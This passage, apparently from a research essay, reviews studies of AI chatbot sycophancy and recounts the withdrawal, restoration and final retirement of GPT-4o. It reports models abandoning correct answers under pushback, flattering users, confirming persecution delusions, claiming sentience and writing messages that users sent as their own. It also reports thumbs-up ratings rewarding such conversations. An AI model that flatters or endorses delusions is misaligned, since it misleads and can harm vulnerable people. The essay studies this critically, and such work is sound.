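Two experiments on sycophancy itself suggest something similar. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Three had system prompts with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day workweek with one of the four versions. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

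In the policy discussions, participants liked the accuracy-first version least. Although instructed to stay respectful, it averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the model with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed back on factual questions, the model with no special instructions ended with the right answer 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants never saw these factual tests, so their ratings do not show that they preferred wrong answers to right ones.

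The studies also found little sign of benefit or harm. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and their emails improved by similar amounts. Sycophancy did not keep them talking longer either. The policy discussions averaged 3.57 exchanges with the accuracy-first version and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With fewer than 60 people per version, though, the studies could have missed small effects.

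*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the view that flattery distorts people's judgment. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions from economics experiments, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

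The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between people with opposing leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

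Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect, so flattery did influence decisions. But even the more sycophantic version did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. One likely reason is that it still gave them useful information along with the praise. Cheng's experiments had no group without a chatbot, so they could not have made this comparison.

Users in this experiment also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers asked them whether they would use the same chatbot again for a later decision, and gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. Users were slightly less willing to reuse the more sycophantic version, though the evidence for this is weak.

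These results conflict with Cheng's less than they seem to. People rate a supportive chatbot above a critical one, but when an ordinary chatbot is already supportive, more support either makes no difference or puts them off. The subject probably matters too, since someone deciding how to divide a sum of money needs less reassurance than someone who has just fought with a sister.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) randomly assigned 224 people to chatbots that either complimented users or kept a neutral tone, and either shifted their position toward the user's or held it. Chatbots that complimented users and shifted their position seemed less authentic and lost trust, while those that shifted in a neutral tone gained trust. Removing a model's compliments but not its agreement could therefore make the problem worse, because users would have less reason to be suspicious.

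People don't reliably notice sycophancy, and when they do, they may keep using the model. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 16 participants followed a sycophantic model's answers in every part of a task. Fifteen of them said afterwards that the model was neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 gave its agreement with their beliefs as the reason. The group was tiny, but the result shows that counting use as satisfaction can be misleading.

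In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, to solve technical problems. Most did not notice which was more sycophantic, and rated the two similarly for helpfulness and reliability. When the more sycophantic chatbot offered no alternative ideas, one participant thought they had asked the wrong sort of question. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted their mistaken theory. Even so, participants felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot.

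ChatGPT's own users are also divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined their posts about its sycophancy. Some complained that praise had become meaningless, or lost confidence in their work when they realized the model flattered everyone. Others valued the validation and used ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy. People who post about a chatbot are not typical users, so the posts are better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

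### Measuring whether people come back

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part and told them when to talk to the chatbot. Researchers can ask participants whether they would return, but people often misjudge their own future behavior, whereas companies can directly measure whether users return.

Meta did so with the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of it, eight of which the company released between August 2024 and April 2025 and compared with earlier ones in seven-day A/B tests. Their measure of "engagement breadth" is close to retention. For each user, they calculate

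active periods / all periods in the test week

and then compare the average for the new version with the average for the old one. If the periods are days and people used the old version on 3 days out of 7, an invented figure, the largest increase Meta reports, 8.8 percent, would bring them to about 3.3 days. Seven of the eight versions increased both this measure and the amount of use among people who were active at all.

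Meta trained mainly on the choices of paid annotators who ranked answers by how engaging they were. It also predicted which answers would get a thumbs-up or keep the user talking, and used those predictions to choose training examples. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and preachy answers became less common. But Meta also added features such as image generation, which itself increased engagement. Nie and colleagues did not test flattery separately or measure whether people were better off.

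Their most useful result for judging OpenAI's methods comes from version 12 of the model, which failed to increase engagement. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. But in the A/B test, people returned no more often, and active users used it 2.9 percent less. Its answers had also filled up with emojis. Predicted approval can therefore rise without an increase in actual use, even when a company is trying to increase both.

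No published experiment appears to have randomly varied only a chatbot's flattery and then tracked whether people chose to come back over the following weeks. For ChatGPT, the closest evidence is the employees' statement that HH increased daily returns, but HH also differed from the previous version in ways other than flattery.

### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025, the month before the GPT-4o update. In one, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and gave them personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. In the other, OpenAI used automated tools to analyze more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users.

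At the end of the trial, the people who had used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users. In the analysis of real conversations, very heavy users also showed more signs of dependence, and a small group of people accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations.

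The studies don't establish that heavy use made people lonely, even though one was a randomized trial. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to it more.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and 200 of 1,000 users are going through a hard time. Half of those 200 use the chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the other 800. By the end of the month, 60 percent of the users going through a hard time are lonely, compared with 15 percent of the others.

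| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| In difficulty | 100, of whom 60 are lonely | 100, of whom 60 are lonely |
| Not in difficulty | 80, of whom 12 are lonely | 720, of whom 108 are lonely |
| Share who are lonely | 72 of 180, or 40 percent | 168 of 820, or 20 percent |

Heavy users are twice as likely to be lonely, although the chatbot did not cause their loneliness. Researchers can reduce the bias in this comparison by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for changes during the study. For example, someone's marriage might break up in the second week, and they might then begin talking to ChatGPT every night.

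Surveys that follow people over time have the same limitation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice, with 439 people completing the second survey. People who used chatbots more intensively at first were more engaged with them later, and sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The chatbots may have caused this, or users may already have been withdrawing from other people for some other reason. None of these studies varied how much the chatbot flattered people, so they can't show whether a more candid model would have made heavy users less lonely.

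### Warning signs in real conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

The two groups may overlap, so adding the numbers could count some people twice. The figures are also weekly, and the number of people affected at some point in a year could be much higher.

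OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can greatly change the estimates. If its method wrongly flagged 35 of every 100,000 users, it would count 280,000 people by mistake, half of the total for psychosis and mania. The method could also miss people who talk about their delusions calmly or never mention them.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused psychosis or mania, because many people develop these conditions without using a chatbot, and some of them will use ChatGPT while they are ill. The estimates also date from after GPT-5 became the default model. OpenAI has not published the same figures for the week of the April update, so readers cannot compare a more flattering model with a less flattering one on this measure.

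Anthropic's records are more useful for studying approval because they include ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgment with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote whole series of romantic messages, which users seemed to send word for word.

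Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though rates were higher when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. For all three kinds, user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average.

This is direct evidence about the kind of thumbs rating that OpenAI used as a reward signal. A company that trains on these ratings without correcting for this pattern will reinforce some of the conversations most likely to mislead people. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering one, so adding a general quality signal may not fully solve the problem.

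The finding is limited because few people rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from the rest. Someone who asks for a complete script and gets one may click thumbs-up because Claude did what they asked, not because it flattered them. The researchers mostly judged potential harm from the text, without knowing what happened afterwards. In a few cases the conversation did show the outcome, such as when users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written because "it wasn't me". These users may well have been happy with the message when they first read it.

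*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people caught up in delusions. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots across hundreds of conversations within a few months. After a message from either the user or the chatbot that expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also preceded longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, but the pattern could also arise because people already absorbed in a relationship with a chatbot are more likely both to bring up love and to keep writing.

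### Counts of mental-health crises

In their New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental-health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who have gone through such episodes and for their families, has collected hundreds of accounts.

A risk can't be calculated from these numbers, because nobody knows how many crises went unreported. Dividing 50 by 800 million users would give a meaninglessly small figure. The reporters found people who were willing to talk, or whose families were, and the Human Line Project hears from people who already suspect that a chatbot was involved. Neither set of cases has a comparison group of similar people who used a less flattering chatbot or none, so neither can show how many of the crises would have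 happened anyway.

The cases are still worth studying because a complete chat log can show whether the user mentioned a delusion first, whether the model endorsed it, and how the user responded. Several logs with the same sequence would be a good reason to run an experiment or change a model. It would also be wrong to wait for a randomized trial before acting, since no ethics board would let researchers encourage a delusion in someone at risk of psychosis. The trials described above mostly recruited from the general population and can't rule out serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people.

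### Comparing the designs

To show that approval, retention and benefit come apart, an experiment would have to vary flattery at random and measure all three.

| Study | What varied at random | Approval | Return | Benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement or disapproval | Higher with endorsement | Stated intention higher | Less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement, neutrality or challenge | Higher with agreement | Most chose the agreeing chatbot to continue | Slightly less satisfied with social life |
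| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking | Higher at first, then fading | More interest in future AI companionship | No discernible effect on well-being |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy first, ordinary or sycophantic | Lowest for accuracy first | No difference in conversation length | No difference in writing quality |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, more sycophantic or no chatbot | Lower with more sycophancy | Slightly less willing to reuse | Less moderation of initial leanings |
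| Nie and colleagues | Whole versions of a model | Predicted by a reward model | Actual use, higher for most versions | Not measured |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing | More thumbs-up in flagged conversations | Not measured | Potential harm judged from the text |

There is good evidence that users don't always benefit from the chatbot responses they approve of. Randomized experiments found this with different chatbots and different measures of benefit, and Anthropic's data show a similar pattern in real users' clicks. The effects on people's lives are mostly small, and an ordinary chatbot may still leave users better informed than no chatbot.

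The evidence that flattery keeps users coming back is weaker. The studies that randomized flattery measured users' stated intentions or a single choice, and the company that measured whether users actually returned did not isolate the effect of flattery. OpenAI could settle the question with an A/B test of two versions that differ only in how much they flatter.

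## The withdrawal, return and final retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has not published such a test. But in August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for all users, and some of them organized a protest to get it back. OpenAI's decisions to restore and later retire the model show how it acted when some users' wishes conflicted with its plans. They are weaker evidence of the appeal of flattery, because GPT-4o and its replacement differed in many other ways.

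### The August reversal

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday, August 7, and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Saved conversations with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5. Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no transition period. Software developers, however, kept access through OpenAI's API, which lets them build its models into their own products. Wu recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

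OpenAI's stated reason for withdrawing GPT-4o was ChatGPT's menu of models, which Altman called a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 came with a router, a program that chooses a suitable model for each request so that users wouldn't have to. OpenAI also removed o3 and other reasoning models that had played no part in the sycophancy scandal, which suggests that flattery was not the main reason for the withdrawal.

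Only days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. One post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Other users had lost a way of working, or suspected that the router was sending them to cheaper models. VentureBeat reported that the router also sent some requests to the wrong model in the first days. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Some of the anger was therefore about GPT-5, and might have been as strong even if GPT-4o had been cold and blunt.

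Around noon in California on Friday, about a day after the launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". Willison recorded the post six minutes after it appeared, although Platformer dates the promise to Sunday. By August 12, GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

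Altman admitted that suddenly removing models that people depended on in their work had been a mistake. He wrote that attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. According to VentureBeat, he planned to make GPT-5 warmer but less polarizing than GPT-4o, and eventually to let each user adjust its personality.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

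Paying users could select GPT-4o again, but ChatGPT did not always use it for their messages. On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. According to The Decoder, it presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". On September 27, after strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Turley said the company was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics" in general. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the system switched models for single messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

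This covered much more than acute distress. Someone who wants to talk about a breakup may be sad but not in danger, and people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant probably wanted it most for such conversations.

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reports that users could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One user wrote that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their "risk tolerance", and that the menu was now "basically UI theater". The forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes OpenAI as explaining that users would "sometimes" see a note under replies written by GPT-5.

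OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not offering an opt-out, since the people most dependent on GPT-4o might have been the first to opt out. Explaining the broader test only after customers had complained is harder to defend. OpenAI could have labeled every rerouted reply, which would have kept the safeguard in place and let people know what they were paying for.

### The final retirement

In late October, Altman took users' questions in a livestream, and more were about GPT-4o than any other topic. He said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He also promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. On November 6, a member of OpenAI's technical staff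 who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, which Wu quotes.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model in August 2025 because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. According to OpenAI, newer models and settings now met those needs, nearly everyone had switched to GPT-5.2, and retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not mention delusions or dependency among GPT-4o's users in the announcement.

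People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that the company was dropping GPT-4o partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, and that it preferred to move users to safer models. Their account is secondhand and anonymous, but it fits both the routing and Altman's remarks in October. It is also compatible with the public explanation, since a company may be more willing to drop a troublesome model once few people use it.

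OpenAI could have told users about the safety concern. By then it was facing lawsuits over the model's alleged role in deaths and delusions, and it may have been reluctant to admit publicly that it could not make the model safe, though this is a guess. Whatever its reason, OpenAI gave users an incomplete explanation, and subscribers who thought the company had simply lost interest in them were arguing against that explanation.

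Individual subscribers got 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, which is difficult to call "plenty of notice". Platformer had argued in August that people deserve at least several months to move to another model, and noted that Anthropic had allowed about two months when it shut down three Claude 3 models. OpenAI's business and education customers kept some access until April 3, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers. Such short notice would make more sense if OpenAI thought the model was hurting people, but it had not told users that.

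Users immediately resumed their protests. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one calling for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o", and some complained that people in romantic relationships with the model would lose it the day before Valentine's Day. During a live podcast on February 6, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman did not discuss the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article also describes some users' attempts to recreate the model through the API.

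This became harder on February 17, when OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API label for the version used in ChatGPT. Wu found that the newest dated version still available to developers was from November 2024. Anyone who switched to it got a model from before the 2025 personality updates. OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT this time.

### What the protesters wrote

Three researchers have analyzed the protesters' posts. All found both affection for the model and anger at the company, but in different proportions, largely because they collected and counted posts differently.

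| Study | Posts | Period | Coded by | Posts expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English | August 6–14, 2025 | Two people | 27 percent |
| Naito | 74 in Japanese, 76 in English | August 8–9, 2025 | One person and GPT-5 | 78 percent in Japanese, 38 percent in English |
| Wu | 57,419 in many languages | August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 15 percent, or 37 percent of posts that gave a reason |

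For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28 percent of them. Two coders read every post and marked whether it fit any of ten descriptions, such as treating the model as a companion. About 27 percent of posts expressed this kind of attachment. One user wrote of a persona called Rui that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Some of these posts were also among the 13 percent that expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency. Nearly 59 percent of all posts fit none of the ten descriptions.

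The instrumental figure is a poor measure of how many people had lost a tool they used for work, because the codebook's instrumental group includes "personal relevance", meaning that the model makes someone feel valued, confident or understood. The coders found this in 143 posts and productivity gains in only 55, or under 4 percent of the total. Even so, one creative professional described GPT-4o as a business partner and its removal without notice as "a huge blow".

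Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned personal grievances into a protest about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about lost choice and phrases about users' rights. Rights came up in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9 percent of the others, which gives a ratio of

0.277 / 0.149 ≈ 1.9

There was no clear difference in expressions of grief or friendship. Nearly all of the increase in mentions of rights seems to come from posts with strong words such as "forced" or "imposed". Of those 31 posts, 52 percent mentioned rights, with a margin of error of about 18 points, compared with 15 percent of the 41 posts that clearly described a loss of choice in milder terms. The rate was also 15 percent in posts with little or no such language. People who write angrily about coercion may also be more likely to write about rights. The paper's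 abstract calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst", which is a stronger claim than this comparison can support.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English reactions from the first 48 hours, mostly on X. Attachment appeared in 58 of 74 Japanese posts and 29 of 76 English ones. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Naito attributes it to a stronger sense of interdependence in East Asian cultures, but it could also come from differences in who uses X in each language or what they use it for. Nearly a third of the English posts were memes, in-jokes or otherwise impossible to classify.

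The study appears to overstate how well its two coders agreed. It gives their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, so their observed agreement was 0.82 before any correction. If both used the six categories about as often as the final counts suggest, they would have agreed on about 40 percent of posts by chance, and kappa would be

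(0.82 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.70

That is still respectable, and an error of this size would not remove the difference between the languages.

Wu, an independent researcher, followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, of which 57,419 were clear enough to classify. The number of posts peaked around the final retirement in February. Some 40 percent of the clear posts included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and a post could count toward two reasons:

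| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37 percent |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31 percent |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29 percent |
| No equivalent replacement | 28 percent |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25 percent |
| Personalized help and a shared history of work | 11 percent |

About 5,100 posts asked only for access to GPT-4o, while nearly 16,000 made only other demands, most often that OpenAI explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. Few asked for compensation. By 2026 the protest was partly about how OpenAI had treated its customers since August, including the routing.

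These figures are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, coded the posts, and one person has so far checked its coding of reasons in a sample of 200. Agreement on the six main reasons was moderate to good. Nobody has yet tested the coding of demands in the same way.

A larger problem with all three studies is that people chose whether to post, and those who felt most strongly were probably more likely to do so. Suppose GPT-4o has 100,000 users and 20,000 of them treat it as a companion. If 10 percent of those 20,000 post once, and 1 percent of the other 80,000 do, attached users will write 2,000 posts and everyone else will write 800. Attachment would then appear in about 71 percent of posts even though only 20 percent of users feel it.

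The posts are good evidence that some people were deeply attached to GPT-4o and that others objected for practical reasons or on principle. They can't show how common either group was among GPT-4o's users, or whether the model helped those who credited it with their recovery. None of the studies separated a liking for flattery from a liking for warmth, humor or good prose. When someone writes that GPT-4o understood them, the model may have agreed with everything they said, or it may have been better than GPT-5 at following what they meant.

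### How many people still used it

In its January notice, OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not specify which users it was counting, and outside estimates varied widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number at about 100,000, based on an unsourced "estimated 100 million" daily users. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* applied the percentage to more than 800 million weekly users and got about 800,000. The Journal wrote that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands.

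The lowest estimate rests on a base that is almost certainly too small. Even if nobody used ChatGPT on more than one day a week, 800 million weekly users would mean an average of about 114 million daily users, and the total rises with the average number of days:

| Average days of use per week | Daily users | 0.1 percent of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 million | 114,000 |
| 2 | 229 million | 229,000 |
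| 3.5 | 400 million | 400,000 |
| 7 | 800 million | 800,000 |

OpenAI has not published the average, but several hundred thousand is more plausible than 100,000. The estimate of 800,000 would be right only if everyone used ChatGPT every day, or if OpenAI had divided GPT-4o's daily users by all weekly users.

Whatever the total, the percentage understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Free users had not been able to select the model since August, yet they presumably count in the 0.1 percent. Later in 2026, about one ChatGPT user in twenty was a subscriber. If subscribers made up the same share of daily users in January, GPT-4o's share among them was

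0.1 percent / 5 percent = 2 percent

Subscribers probably use ChatGPT more often than other people do, so they may make up a larger share of daily users than of all users. If they made up a tenth of daily users, 1 percent of them would be using GPT-4o.

OpenAI had also made GPT-4o inconvenient to use. By early 2026, people had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, according to To Vima, and the router could still switch them to another model when they raised emotional topics. A daily figure leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o only on other days that week. But Willison pointed out that many people had stuck with GPT-4o because it was the default, so its use before August is an equally poor measure of how many preferred it.

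OpenAI was therefore right that few people, even subscribers, still used GPT-4o. But Altman had promised to decide the model's future by watching how much people used it, and the company controlled much of what determined that.

### Choice and protection

The people who protested saw the removal as an avoidable loss. They had paid for a choice of models, and some had spent months learning to work with GPT-4o. One Reddit user whom Willison quotes accepted that GPT-5 might be better at coding, but relied on the old model for creative collaboration and "emotional nuance". Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* describes professionals who found their document systems broken overnight and could turn only to a Reddit board and an unhelpful support address.

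Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. He called its retirement "evil". Nobody can verify what he would have done without the model, but OpenAI would need strong evidence to contradict his account of his own life. The protesters' objection to paternalism is most persuasive in cases like his, since many adults make riskier choices than talking to a chatbot and no company stops them.

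A right to choose among the products on sale supports a demand for long notice, honest labels and a way to take saved conversations and settings elsewhere. It is a weaker argument for making OpenAI run GPT-4o forever, because it does not oblige a company to keep selling any particular product.

Clinicians and researchers worry that the features people loved were also the dangerous ones. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who sits on a well-being council that OpenAI set up, called GPT-4o "very sycophantic" and said it "kept a lot of people glued to it". A person in the middle of a delusion may value a model because it confirms the delusion, and would be among the last to ask for a different one, so the choices of satisfied users are a poor safeguard for such people. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this concern some support, since participants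 given a warmer chatbot were slightly more likely to want it more while liking it less.

The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbot delusions, says most of the 300 cases it has compiled involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, by Wu's count, so it would probably account for most cases even if other models were equally risky. Comparing the models' risk fairly would require the number of cases per million hours of conversation with each model, which nobody has published.

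Attachment alone is also weak evidence of harm. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist who runs a hospital in Connecticut, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attachment didn't surprise him, because people also form strong feelings for cars and houses. Five days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3, according to Platformer. They mourned the loss of its voice, although the model had never been at the center of a flattery scandal. Some surely came for the party, but the event suggests that people can miss a chatbot for its character.

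Both sides have reason to object to a sudden withdrawal. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practice social skills, and that some users would grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. If depending on a chatbot is risky, cutting off a dependent person without warning is risky too. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, made a similar point about advice. ChatGPT should be more careful when people ask whether to leave a partner, but someone who already relies on it for such decisions may be hurt if that help suddenly ends. A gradual change, with support for the most attached users, would address more of both sides' concerns than the August or February removal did.

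### Did OpenAI yield to its subscribers?

The restoration looks like a commercial decision because of its speed and terms. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged GPT-4o's failures with vulnerable users only days before the launch, yet it promised to bring the model back after about a day of complaints. It then restored access only for paying users. A subscription is a poor test of whether someone can use a risky model safely, since the people most attached to the model may also be the most willing to pay. Altman's promise to watch usage also tied the model's future to continued demand, which dependency can increase.

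Naito also argues that users' attachment to a model makes later safety changes politically or commercially difficult, so companies may keep old models longer than they should. The August reversal fits this argument, but Naito's 150 posts from two days can show only that people were upset. Naito had no data on cancellations or on OpenAI's reasoning.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that users hate sudden changes to products they depend on, and that OpenAI corrected its mistake as a sensible company would. Platformer compared ChatGPT with Google Docs, whose developers release new features slowly because even small changes anger millions of people. OpenAI's other concessions support this explanation, since a company that only wanted to keep lonely people talking would have had no reason to bring back o3. OpenAI restored that model along with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, raised the limits on GPT-5's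 reasoning mode, and planned to display which model was answering.

Cost can explain why OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to paying subscribers, even if users' attachment to the model played no part. Altman limited GPT-4.5 to the most expensive individual plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Keeping several old models available to 700 million weekly users would have been expensive, and subscribers at least pay for some of the computing they use.

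These two explanations overlap, since responding to customers is usually good for business. They differ on whether OpenAI would put subscribers' wishes ahead of a safety concern. In August it did so to some extent, restoring a model with known failings before it had a router to catch sensitive conversations. In September it put safety first and imposed the router on people who were paying to avoid GPT-5. OpenAI was still under pressure to please users in October, when Turley wrote in his "code orange" message that the safer model was not connecting with them.

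The final retirement went against the most vocal paying users, which rules out the crudest version of the commercial explanation, that OpenAI would keep any model people were attached to as long as they paid. It does less damage to a more careful version, because by then there was little money at stake. Suppose that 400,000 people used GPT-4o each day, that all of them paid $20 a month, and that every one of them canceled. OpenAI would lose

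400,000 × $20 × 12 = $96 million a year

or about 0.4 percent of the $25 billion in revenue it expected for 2026. Some users paid more than $20, and others used the model less than daily, but most would probably not have canceled. Against this loss, the company could count the savings from no longer running an old model and a lower risk of further lawsuits. A firm that cared only about profit might well have made the same decision.

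In August, OpenAI could not have known how many subscribers would leave. It had just replaced every model in ChatGPT at once, and the anger seemed widespread. No cancellation figures have been published, so it is unclear how serious the threat was. Altman made his promise too soon for the company to have learned much from return visits, so he was probably responding to the complaints themselves. By January, OpenAI had six months of usage data and knew that nearly everyone had stopped using GPT-4o. It had also used feedback from the model's admirers to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, so it could retire GPT-4o while keeping some of its appeal.

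## Tests of sycophancy in GPT-4o and its successors

OpenAI wanted its later models to keep what people had liked about GPT-4o without the flattery. Tests suggest that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. A more conversational model, released in November 2025, did somewhat worse with vulnerable users than the version before it, though later models recovered most of the loss. It is harder to tell whether ordinary flattery also came back, because OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 contain no sycophancy score.

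### How testers score sycophancy

The easiest form of sycophancy to score is agreement with false claims. A tester asks a model a factual question, then asks it again with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Only questions that the model got right the first time count, since otherwise ignorance would look like flattery:

sycophancy rate = correct answers abandoned / correct answers given at first

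If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 20 of those 80 answers, its rate is 25 percent. Calculating this rate requires no judgment about tone, but a model could pass the test and still praise a terrible business plan.

Testers have no answer key for judging whether a model has validated a poor decision, so they need another standard. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used the verdicts of Reddit users. Others have people or a second language model rate each answer, so the result depends on the rater's threshold for excessive validation.

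Delusions are harder still, because the model may have to disagree with someone who is frightened. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of the response the company wants. After many earlier messages, a user writes that planes are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges the user's fear but states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests talking to a professional, friend or relative.

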